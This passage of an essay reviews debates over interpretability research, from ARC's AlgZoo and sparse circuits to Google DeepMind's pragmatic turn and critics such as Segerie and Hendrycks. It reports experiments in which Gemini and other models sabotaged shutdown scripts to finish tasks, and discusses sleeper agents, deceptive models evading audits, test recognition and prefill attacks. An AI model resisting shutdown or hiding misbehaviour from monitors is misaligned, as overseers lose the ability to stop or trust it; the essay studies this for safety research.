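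In another test, Drori used sentences like "When Leo was at the shop, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". A circuit can get this right by using Leo's gender, or by choosing the opposite of Mia's. The second rule fails when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right answer on 81% of these same-gender sentences, so it can't have been relying on that rule. But many of the circuits the search extracted from the model got almost all of them wrong.

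Drori disabled parts by setting them to zero, because this gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation that Gao and colleagues used. He thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it needed about 100 parts for the "he" or "she" task. His results count against the search method rather than against sparse training. One commenter explained that the search can give misleading results because, when it disables a great many parts, it can pick a combination whose effects happen to cancel out in the right way. The commenter suggested disabling random or adversarially chosen subsets instead.

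The bracket circuit is more credible than most because Gao and colleagues used it to predict new mistakes in the full model. Those predictions would probably have failed if the circuit were only an artifact of the search.

Anthropic's circuit tracing, which Gao counts as another ambitious approach, gives up some rigour to work on frontier models. It has a similar weakness, which *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model whose true computation the researchers knew. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that produced the same behaviour. Such an explanation leaves out the intermediate step that an investigator would need to see to tell whether a model first recognised a test and then changed its answer.

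### How far full understanding has come

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, released a test of the ambitious goal of understanding whole networks in January 2026. The test, *AlgZoo*, is a set of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC believes it more or less fully understands models with up to 32 parameters. It put substantial effort into understanding a model with 432 parameters but failed.

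ARC defines an explanation unusually precisely. Researchers have to estimate a model's accuracy by deduction from its parameters, without running it on examples. The easier of ARC's two standards is to match the precision of random sampling for the same amount of computation. The harder one, which ARC calls full understanding, limits the coincidences in the explanation, measured in bits. Each yes-or-no fact that researchers have to check adds one bit, and anything they leave unexplained adds more. The total should be no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model.

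The smallest model that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and compares two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁. Its choice depends on the sign of

Δ = *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁,

where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive and depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four regions, the larger coefficient is always on the side that makes the answer correct. In the other two, the model is right as long as the coefficients are almost equal, and they match to about one part in 2¹¹. From this ARC deduced an error rate of about 1/(2π × 2¹¹), or one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of examples. The checks cost about 40 bits in total (14 for the signs and sizes of parameters, 4 for the four easy regions and 22 for the two near-equalities), and ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation involved.

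The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so checking every one soon becomes impossible. The 432-parameter model has 16 neurons, reads 10 numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one position left out. This was enough to design a better model by hand, with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the original model's other 11 neurons are more densely connected, and ARC could not turn its partial account into an estimate of that model's accuracy. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to match random sampling on that model. In his August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Jacob Hilton still presented that target as surprisingly difficult.

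This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to understand a model with billions of parameters, though parameter count alone may exaggerate the gap. In a tiny model, each neuron has to do several jobs. Gao and colleagues found that their models became easier to interpret as they got larger, when the number of non-zero parameters was held fixed. But they have not tried to meet ARC's standard, and their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, which requires less than a complete account of the model. So far, researchers can get either readable circuits for selected tasks in a specially trained model or a nearly full understanding of a few dozen parameters.

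### Hidden structure and the higher ceiling

The main objection in the replies to Gao's essay is that "full understanding" is either impossible or much less than the phrase suggests. No person could hold all the detail of an advanced model in their head. They might instead study only what is relevant to a particular question, such as whether the model would ever sabotage its developers. But to be certain of the answer, they would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model makes it wrong, so they would again have to deal with all the detail.

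Gao's side could settle for strong evidence instead of certainty. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but thinks that networks' behavior makes it hard in practice. When researchers disable one part of a network, others may compensate. Suppose a part normally adds 5 units of support for an answer, and disabling it causes a second part to add an extra 4. The researchers would measure an effect of only 1 and might dismiss the first part as unimportant. Some attention heads also reduce support for the correct answer, so disabling them can improve performance. Both problems make it harder to learn what a part does by removing it, which is how most circuit tests work. The commenter also asks what still separates ambitious researchers from the pragmatists if they will accept incomplete evidence.

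Another commenter replies that ambitious work could achieve more. Pragmatic methods tend to find a useful signal, such as a probe for deception, and then optimise against it, which favours models that it fails to detect. Researchers who understood why a model was deceptive could correct the cause, and their methods might also be harder to evade. This is a good reason to want the ambitious programme to succeed, but the claim about evasion is untested, and the first commenter's objection about hidden structure also applies to it.

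The argument also depends on when powerful AI arrives. The second commenter considers a research agenda promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, and thinks powerful AI is plausibly more than a few years away. If it arrives as early as Amodei thought possible, a method that works now would be worth more, even if it could achieve less in the long run. The two commenters disagree more about the prospects of ambitious work than about whether to fund it. The first still wants it in the overall portfolio and agrees that much of it is more likely to apply to very different future systems. Gao concedes that fully understanding neural networks may not be possible, but defends the attempt as a big bet with a big payoff.

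## The case for concrete problems with measurable progress

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once shared Gao's ambition. During its year of work on sparse autoencoders, it measured progress largely by how closely they reconstructed a model's activations. Google DeepMind now regards this as a tactical error. A perfect reconstruction would be extremely useful, but nobody could say what a slightly more accurate one would make possible, so the team could learn little from a better score about whether sparse autoencoders were worth building. In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering to work on concrete problems and proxy tasks.

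Better models were part of the reason. By 2025 they recognised tests and exploited loopholes in how they were graded, so researchers could study behaviour they previously had to imagine. The team also found the results of ambitious work, including its own, disappointing. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, describes Nanda's view of the field as moving from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". Which is the better bet depends on the probability and size of each benefit, and nobody knows those numbers. As an invented example, a 5% chance of reducing risk by 100 units is worth 5 units on average, and a 60% chance of reducing it by 10 is worth 6. If the 5% were 10% instead, the ambitious bet would be worth 10 units, well above the other's 6.

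### From a theory of change to a two-week check

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a piece of research is supposed to reduce a risk. The team's focused projects start from one. If the aim is to catch a scheming model, a project might go like this:

1. State the theory of change. Developers would be safer if they could catch a model that is scheming against them.
2. Name a goal that this depends on, which the team calls a North Star. One candidate is identifying the hidden goals of powerful future models.
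3. Turn the goal into a proxy task. Some researchers train a secret goal into a model organism, and others who don't know the goal try to discover it.
4. Try the simplest methods on the task, and develop new ones only if these fail.
5. After a fixed time, check whether the approach is working and decide whether to continue.

The team's test of a proxy task is whether success at it would make you more confident that you had made progress towards the real goal. If it wouldn't, you need a different task. Reconstruction error fails this test. The hidden-goal task does better, but in the version the team discusses, the investigators had a dataset containing some of the suspicious documents that had put the goal into the model. Some of their solutions therefore amounted to a clever text search, and the team is very unsure whether these would work on a real hidden goal.

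A good task can also rule out an easy solution that won't be available later. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised, wanted to control what a model learns when its training data contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove, such as hints that the model is in training. Developers would normally fix this with better data, so Casademunt and Juang put a misleading cue in every training example and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they removed the directions for unwanted concepts from the activations during training. For one direction *v* of length 1, this means replacing each activation *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*, so that the model can't use *v* to fit the data. The method can help prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more broadly.

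The simplest methods include changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, training a probe, steering, and prefill attacks, in which researchers force the model's answer to begin with words such as "My secret plan is" and let the model continue. The team thinks that interpretability researchers, including its own members, are biased towards intellectually satisfying techniques, which are slower to run and leave more room for bugs. It does not object to a complicated method that beats the simple ones on an important task.

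The team also tells interpretability researchers to follow their comparative advantage. They have experience working with activations, finding hypotheses nobody thought to look for, and testing explanations of strange behaviour when nobody knows the right answer. They should choose problems where this experience ought to help, but they should still try the simple methods, even on a problem they picked because they expected those methods to fail.

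Some projects begin with curiosity instead of a task. The team recommends starting these in a setting that resembles future systems in important ways, exploring freely for a fixed period, and then finding a task that would show whether the insight is real. In its own work, the team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising, and to drop it if not. Researchers can extend the period once or try a different approach to the same problem.

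Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin explored in this way when they compared a base model with a version given reasoning training. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. The base model could continue such a sentence fairly well if given the first word. Venhoff and Arcuschin guessed that reasoning training had mostly taught the model *when* to backtrack. To test this, they let the base model write the solutions and used the reasoning model only to decide when to steer it into backtracking. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The team considers it perfectly acceptable to devise the task after having the idea, as they did here.

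### The safety questions the team selects

In its companion post on theories of change, Google DeepMind describes interpretability as good at producing qualitative insights but poor at producing complete or precise explanations. The team therefore looks for safety questions that a partial explanation can answer.

A leading example of a concrete problem is determining whether a model that took a harmful action was scheming or confused. A single incident has a limited number of plausible explanations, and each predicts what the model would do in slightly different circumstances. Investigators can change the circumstances and see which prediction holds. Someone trying to prove that a model is aligned has no similar list of possibilities to test. Evidence about one incident is also useful to anyone who wants AI progress to slow down, because they need to show that a warning sign was real. Such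 evidence is most valuable when a model misbehaves rarely, since constant misbehaviour would be convincing without it.

Even one incident can be hard to explain if the model reasoned at length first. Circuit methods usually study a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. By the team's estimate, a model with 50 layers can perform about 100 steps in sequence in one pass, but about 100,000 while it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The team has supervised work that treats each written sentence as a step instead. Researchers let the model finish its reasoning 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, then calculate

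importance = P(right answer | reasoning up to and including the sentence) − P(right answer | reasoning before the sentence).

A step with a large difference deserves closer study, but with 100 runs on each side, a gap of a few percentage points could easily be noise. The calculation doesn't require access to activations.

The team also wants to help other kinds of safety work where the usual methods are weak. For example, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to recognize when it was being tested. Researchers could also compare a model before and after a safety technique is applied to find out what changed, or study which changes to training would make a model's written reasoning less informative.

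Monitoring is part of AI control, which tries to get useful work out of a possibly misaligned model while preventing it from doing serious damage. The team sees a role for probes and for investigating what they flag, but makes only modest claims about how much interpretability can contribute here. Researchers can evaluate most control measures by having a model try its best to defeat them. The success of a measure that reads activations also depends on how the model happens to represent things, and the team knows of no equally robust way to evaluate how much such a measure helps.

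### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines why the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model behaved this way.

In the experiment, Gemini solves maths problems at a computer's command line. It runs a command called next_task to get each problem, and must submit all its answers at the end. On its third call, it gets a message that the next call will shut the machine down. If Gemini allows the shutdown, it can't submit its answers. It also has access to the shutdown script, which it could try to disable.

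One explanation for resistance is that Gemini values its own survival. Another is that it has two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and it is unclear which takes priority. In the original version, it called next_task immediately in only 7% of 1,000 episodes. The team counted everything else as non-compliance, including a brief look around the files before obeying, so the other 93% were not all sabotage. Often it tried to submit its answers early or save its work. When the team warned it in the prompt about the shutdown message and told it to comply, compliance rose to 84%. In the remaining episodes, it sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the permission to run it.

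The team then read Gemini's chain of thought. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, it had written about needing to complete its task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of these episodes, it had also questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The team concluded that Gemini was probably confused about priorities, and wrote a clearer prompt to test this.

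| Condition | Immediate compliance, 1,000 episodes each |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, plus a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

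OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 episodes each. This is strong evidence that most of the resistance did not come from a desire to survive. It doesn't rule out rare resistance, since a model that resisted in 0.3% of episodes would still have about a 5% chance of complying in all 1,000 (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The clearer prompt settled which instruction had priority, but it also told Gemini to keep calling next_task. The team added this because Gemini had sometimes done nothing after the message, since it thought that was how to accept the shutdown. Some of the apparent resistance was therefore a failed attempt to obey. This fits the confusion explanation, but it means that not all of the last 16 percentage points came from settling the priority.

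The higher-stakes test is less informative than it looks. The team threatened Gemini with replacement only under the clear prompt, where compliance was already perfect. A mild preference for survival might have been easier to detect under the ambiguous prompt, where it could have pushed compliance below 84%. The team accepts that such a preference is possible and concludes that the setting is too noisy to measure it. Their later summary, that Gemini "was simply confused", is a stronger claim.

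The explanation may not fit other models as well. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade reports trying several clearer prompts, the most emphatic of which gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". These reduced the resistance of OpenAI's reasoning models but did not end it. Google DeepMind also tested Palisade's prompts in its own version of the experiment and found them less effective than its own wording. For *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Wording and placement matter a great deal, but nobody has shown that confusion accounts for all of the resistance.

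A commenter on Google DeepMind's study proposed a different reading, in which Gemini understood that shutdown would get in its way but gave explicit instructions more weight. Staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, so a capable model may work out that it should avoid shutdown even if it places no value on survival. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency for the same intermediate steps to be useful for different goals. A team member replied that a narrow version of this is enough to explain the results, with Gemini protecting only the task it has been given. In the team member's view, the results do not suggest that training has given Gemini a general habit of self-preservation. The commenter saw little difference, since a model that reasons this way about one task could do the same for many others.

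The experiment can't settle this dispute, because both sides would expect Gemini to comply when the instructions are clear and when the task is already finished. It also shows that investigators who consider only scheming and confusion will miss an important possibility, which is that a model might have no hidden goal, understand its situation, and still remove whatever stands between it and its task.

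The study is still a good example of choosing a question before a method. The team wanted to know whether apparently misaligned behaviour was in fact misaligned, and applying white-box methods to a frontier model would have been expensive. They found a possible explanation by reading the chain of thought and tested it by changing the prompt, so the conclusion didn't depend on Gemini's written reasoning being truthful. The team used to believe that work on internals was inherently more rigorous than this, but now thinks rigour comes from trying to disprove explanations and combining several sources of evidence. However, the investigation was easy because Gemini's concerns appeared in its written reasoning. Investigators would have fewer hypotheses to test if a model hid its reasons or wrote down less of its reasoning.

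### Succeeding at the task without reaching the goal

A proxy task can mislead the researchers who rely on it. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions and still be useless against strategic deception. This danger grows as researchers optimise for the score.

Google DeepMind recommends that researchers regularly check how their proxy could diverge from the goal, test their methods on different data, and replace the task when it stops being informative. Researchers can also add restrictions that imitate a future problem. For instance, if they expect to study models smarter than themselves, they could avoid reading a current model's outputs and show them only to a weaker model. If even the best available task is a very poor proxy, the team would usually wait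 until better models exist.

One commenter doubted that today's natural behaviour is a good guide to future models. Prefill attacks may work now only because current models don't check for them. It might be more informative to build a model organism that can recognise prefill attacks and see which methods still work. The team member who replied was willing to use model organisms to test a specific prediction like this, but not to explore them freely in the hope of finding something useful, because their quirks may come from the way researchers made them. This distinction seems sensible, although either kind of task still requires a guess about what future models will be like. Two careful researchers could apply the team's test to the same task and disagree about whether success should change their minds.

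### Discoveries that nobody planned

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to starting from a theory of change. In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, he argued that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity, and that the uses of the greatest breakthroughs are nearly impossible to predict. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. Ngo also worried that pragmatic work could drift from fixing misalignment to collecting evidence that persuades politicians and company leaders.

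Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work. Ngo thinks a contribution has to be principled to be reliably positive, whereas Shah expects incremental safety work to reduce risk substantially overall, even if some of it backfires.

The post agrees with much of Ngo's point about curiosity, accepting that undirected research may produce the most important insights and that some of the field should continue with it, though team members disagree about how much of it to do. But it argues that curiosity-driven research already attracts more people than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it, so the next researcher should probably do something more pragmatic. The numbers make this plausible but don't prove it. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent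 of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, and the team finds it hard to tell how crowded ambitious reverse engineering is.

The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and gives particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives in two to five years. But it would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks most long-term progress consists of shorter steps. Ngo would presumably reply that nobody can identify the steps towards a theory that doesn't exist yet.

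David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, answered the post with a historical example in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). The glassmakers of Murano were making spectacles, a practical product, when Galileo used their glass to improve the telescope. The Venetian senate valued the instrument because it revealed distant ships. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had hoped to help answer the great scientific questions of his time, and Bau agreed and revised the text. With that correction, the example supports curiosity guided by a definite question, which is close to what the team recommends. Bau disagrees with the team more deeply about goals. He thinks the most important use of interpretability is to help people learn from AI, and he values research into what thinking is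 even if it has no practical use.

The most relevant evidence against a strict two-week check comes from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for validating a result but not especially helpful while looking for one. His team began steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 because they wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in deployment. Another project began with the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is. Researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal, then found that the direction along which the activations varied most seemed to represent how much the model was acting as the Assistant. They could formulate a concrete task only after this, such as testing whether strengthening the direction makes a model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind thinks they might have found nothing if they had insisted on a task from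 the start. It attributes their success partly to unusually good judgement and early access to new frontier models, where there is plenty left to discover, and doubts that many other researchers have the same advantages. That is probably true of access, but it also makes the two-week check a safeguard for researchers who are less sure of finding something rather than a general rule about how discoveries happen.

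### Whether baselines crowd out understanding

Ngo and Bau worry that some research will never begin, while Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (May 2026), worries about which projects will survive once they have begun. He distinguishes between learning something true about how a model works and improving a chosen measure, such as how often a monitor catches deception. Pragmatic interpretability is meant to do both. But studying a model's internals takes more effort than using black-box methods. If researchers also have to beat those methods, they will keep the projects that improve the measure and abandon those that only produce understanding. They may end up slower than researchers who ignored internals, without having learned much science.

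Yogesh's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, in which a language model translates another model's activations into ordinary text. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the translator may describe something that isn't there. Yogesh concludes that the method explains little about how the model works and could mislead anyone who uses it for safety. However, a good proxy task ought to expose misleading explanations, so the example counts more against choosing an easy measure than against using measures at all.

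The original post partly anticipated this criticism. It treats comparison with baselines as crucial when researchers claim to have a better method. If they claim to understand something relevant to safety, they can instead make a prediction that would probably fail if they were wrong. For example, the team claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, removing the direction should make the model comply, and the team could test that without comparing their method to another.

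But the team also thinks that interpretability contributes to safety today mostly through methods, because current models are too different from future ones for most facts about them to matter directly. It would also judge ambitious reverse engineering by its results on tasks. If enough of the field adopted this standard, a researcher with a true but not yet useful explanation could struggle to justify continuing, much as Yogesh fears. The team replies that it wants more pragmatism than there is now, and that reverse engineering should remain one bet among several. How well this protects slow work depends on who funds it and how long they are willing to wait.

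## The case for putting less weight on interpretability

Google DeepMind's team wants interpretability methods to be compared with simpler ones on each task. Some critics expect the simpler methods to do better on most tasks, and think interpretability should get a smaller share of the people and money in AI safety. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues report growing concern within the field that much interpretability research has had no practical impact.

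### Segerie's attack on twenty theories of change

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) examines 20 theories of change listed by Neel Nanda and rejects most of them. His most general objection is that whatever people want to achieve with interpretability, they could probably achieve it better by other means. He argues that people who want AI companies to cooperate should work on governance, and that those who want companies to check models before release should write behavioural tests. In early 2025 he reviewed the essay and estimated how likely each claim was to be right.

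| What interpretability was supposed to do | Segerie's objection in 2023 | His later estimate that he was right |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what future systems will do | Researchers explain surprises only after behavioural tests have revealed them | Over 90% |
| Check a model for deception | This is far beyond current tools, and prompting is easier | 30–70% |
| List all of a model's features and look for dangerous ones | A feature is not dangerous by itself | 70–90% |
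| Reverse engineer the whole network | Nobody has said what the finished explanation would look like | Over 90% |
| Find the model's goal and replace it | Promising, but steering may add little to prompting | 30–70% |
| Learn new facts from a model's internals without deploying it | Reading new knowledge out of a network is too hard | 70–90% |

Although Segerie was judging his own claims, he conceded that some were weaker than he had thought. Sparse autoencoders worked much better than he had expected, though he still doubts that a list of features could show that a model is safe. Suppose researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a sleeper agent, a model deliberately trained to misbehave only when its input contains a certain trigger. If the texts used to train the autoencoder never include the trigger, he expects that no feature for deception will appear. He also qualified his view on learning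 from models' internals, because Schut and colleagues had found concepts inside the chess program AlphaZero that helped skilled players improve.

His general complaint is harder to assess. In the review, he could not name one mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods on a practical task with a realistic model. The later steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a plausible counterexample, since behavioural tests alone had shown no misalignment.

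### Why a deception audit might find nothing

Segerie criticized auditing for deception at length because he regarded it as the field's main motivation. He first argued that the tools were far from ready. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had described eight levels of interpretability, and only the top two offered any way to deal with deception. Segerie thought the field had reached level two and had already found negative results at level four. He couldn't see how explaining an arbitrary circuit, such as the one that completes a sentence with the right name, would help.

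Better tools might not help either, because a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception during the audit. Hubinger compares such a model to a factory cleaning robot that has no plan for what to do in a jungle. The model could behave well because it has concluded that behaving well serves its goals whenever someone is watching, without having planned what it will do when nobody is. This is a serious problem for the argument that deception must leave a trace, since auditors would have to recognise a fairly ordinary piece of reasoning as dangerous.

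Segerie also doubts that researchers could recognise a dangerous part if they found one. A feature for guns may only show that a model can identify guns, and a model needs some representation of lying to spot other people's lies. The danger may also come from harmless parts combining with each other and with the outside world. For example, if a model follows instructions in a recipe book, most of the explanation for its behaviour is in the book.

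Even a perfect audit might not change much. Segerie cites Rohin Shah's argument that if the audit finds the model safe, releasing it without an audit would have been fine too. If the audit finds it dangerous, its developer holds it back, but a less careful company may release a similar one. This argument seems too pessimistic about what developers can learn when a model fails an audit, although they have to understand the fault well enough to fix it.

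Segerie preferred to look for deception with prompts, consistency checks and model organisms, and to watch for its prerequisites, such as long-term goals and a model's awareness of its own situation. Above all, he wanted to prevent deception. He thought a model couldn't plan a takeover in a single forward pass, so it would have to reason in writing, where developers could read its plans. He put the chance that powerful models would reason this way at about 60%, while Fabien Roger, who had proposed the hypothesis, put it at about 20%.

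Events have supported the first half of this argument better than the second. The first major audits for deception were behavioural, including a demonstration by Apollo Research that used only prompts. But Anthropic showed that simple probes could catch sleeper agents. This surprised Segerie, though he wanted to know whether the result would hold for a model that nobody had trained to be harmful.

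His bet on readable reasoning now looks worse, because recent models write down less of their reasoning. Developers can also make this reasoning unreliable by training on it, since a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. In November 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, could not tell whether Google DeepMind does this intentionally. Behavioural tests aren't a safe fallback either, because models may evade them. Redwood Research adds that training may have accidentally hidden misbehaviour without removing it.

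### Objections that reach too far

Some of Segerie's objections concern the whole field. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety, were about interpretability. He thought many of the participants could reduce risk more by building benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, working on the technical side of regulation, demonstrating dangerous behaviour to the public, or training models to withstand attacks. He also pointed out that understanding a technology doesn't make it safe, giving the example of atomic bombs, which physicists understand.

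The point about numbers was reasonable. Even Richard Ngo, who strongly disagreed with the essay, accepted that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight, and by 2025 Segerie was pleased that ARENA and similar programmes had diversified. But if too many students work on interpretability, that is a reason to move some of them to other topics, and it doesn't show that the research has little value.

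Segerie warned that interpretability could help build more capable models, and that models trained against an interpretability tool would learn to fool it. Shah objected that both warnings apply to nearly every technique for building aligned models. Shah suspected that Segerie really wanted a very long pause in AI development, in which case Segerie should have argued against alignment research in general. This is a fair reading, since Segerie does hope to slow AI development down for decades. Anyone who expects development to continue has less reason to accept his ranking.

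A reply called *against blanket arguments against interpretability* argues that a critique this broad has to show that interpretability would not noticeably improve safety in the vast majority of plausible futures. Listing the weaknesses of current work does not show this. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, read the original essay while deciding whether to do more interpretability work. He was mostly unpersuaded, because he thought the obvious response to unimpressive work was to do better work.

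Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research drew the narrower conclusion that mechanistic interpretability probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. By his rough standard for success, researchers would need to understand almost any randomly chosen part of the model very well. Even if human concepts made the explanation 1,000 times shorter than the model, explaining a trillion-parameter model would take about 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Greenblatt is more hopeful about work that starts from high-level properties of a model, with or without access to its internals. His objection counts heavily against trying to understand whole networks, but hardly at all against building a monitor that detects misuse.

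### Hendrycks on complex systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has made a similar distinction for years, though his titles suggest a broader criticism. In a co-written list of open problems from 2022, he rated "transparency" three out of three for importance but only one for both neglectedness and tractability. The field already had plenty of funding, and it had repeatedly missed its own goals, such as finding a function that someone else had hidden in a model. Honest AI, which means getting models to assert only what they hold to be true, scored three, three and two on the same measures. But the list included the idea that researchers might find out what a model holds to be true by analysing its internal representations, so his preferred area needed interpretability too.

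In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) expect mechanistic interpretability to keep failing because a large model is a complex system, with a vast number of parts that influence one another weakly. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following each molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. People can't fully explain their own choices either, and a driver may not know why they chose one parking space over the next.

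Another argument for putting less weight on interpretability is that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out some of what a model does. A frontier model's parameters take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If so short an explanation captured what the model does, developers could presumably have built a much smaller model. Short explanations will tend to leave out the unusual cases, where accidents are most likely.

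This is a strong argument against certifying a whole model with a readable explanation. It is much weaker against explaining one event, because finding out why a model closed a string with the wrong quotation mark doesn't require compressing the entire model. Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study without being discouraged. But biologists mostly succeed by choosing a convenient level of description, such as the cell or the organ, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

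They also argue from the field's record, calling the returns "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried another dataset. Google DeepMind spent months studying a circuit in its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, but its explanation of the circuit became less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

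Most of these failures concern particular tools. The newsletter edition of the essay reports that Google DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability as a whole, whereas the main edition mentions only sparse autoencoders.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would put the effort into representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthen or suppress them. They credit it with making models more honest, more resistant to attack and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects. They object to the search for circuits and complete mechanisms, but much of what they would fund is still interpretability in the broad sense, since representation engineering consists largely of probing and steering.

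Potts rejects the claim that interpretability has led to no improvements, but he concedes most of the point on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's later training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, neither step required finding a circuit. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail. The problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5's tests suggest that this time has come sooner than he may have expected.

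### Evidence that other people will act on

If an interpretability tool detects a misaligned model, someone still has to withdraw the model or spend much more on safety. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), Greenblatt doubts that evidence from a model's internals alone would persuade decision-makers to do so. He imagines a well-tested tool that reports that an action will have terrible consequences and is probably not accidental, but people can't see the harm even after hearing an explanation. He expects decision-makers to do little unless the evidence rests at least partly on behaviour they can understand.

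This could happen to a reasonable person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector flags 80% of deceptive models and 1% of honest ones, and an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain model is deceptive. If the official trusts the detector, a flag should raise that estimate to about 90%. But suppose the official thinks there is a 50% chance that the detector measures something irrelevant, and that it would then flag 30% of deceptive and honest models alike. A flag should now raise the estimate to only about 28%. Eliminating the 1% of false alarms would barely change that estimate, because the doubt is about what the detector measures.

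One commenter replied to Greenblatt that doctors act on abnormal brain recordings before a patient shows any symptoms, because earlier cases have established the connection. Greenblatt agreed that a good record would make a detector more convincing, but thought it might take many confirmed cases in production models. Another commenter expected researchers to investigate whatever a detector flagged until they found behaviour to show, so the problem would rarely arise. A third said that behaviour doesn't always persuade people either. Google's Gemini once told a user to kill himself, and the news seemed to change little, though someone else had heard European policymakers cite it. Greenblatt didn't support his claim with historical cases, such as tobacco or the ozone layer, so it remains a plausible guess about politics. His claim conflicts with Amodei's hope that interpretability will provide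 the "smoking gun".

Redwood Research recommends that work on detecting misalignment should either help find bad behaviour or be robust enough, and use few enough resources, for developers to improve their training against it. A tool might find an input on which the model does something plainly terrible, though researchers who search too hard might make any model look misaligned. Readings of the model's internals could also trigger commitments a company made in advance, and staff who trust the readings could restrict the model more tightly.

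Researchers choosing a target should therefore ask who has to act on the answer and how much they would lose by acting. An operator needs little persuading to send a flagged conversation to a second check. By this standard, test recognition and deliberate underperformance are good targets, because the results are changes in behaviour, such as a higher rate of misconduct or a better score. Explaining a harmful action is also a good target, since the action is already on record and the model's internals are needed only to help interpret it. A deception detector is a poor target if its flag is the only evidence and the response is to withdraw a profitable model. A certificate that a model is aligned has the opposite problem, because a developer eager to release the model may believe the certificate too easily.

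### The cost in added capabilities

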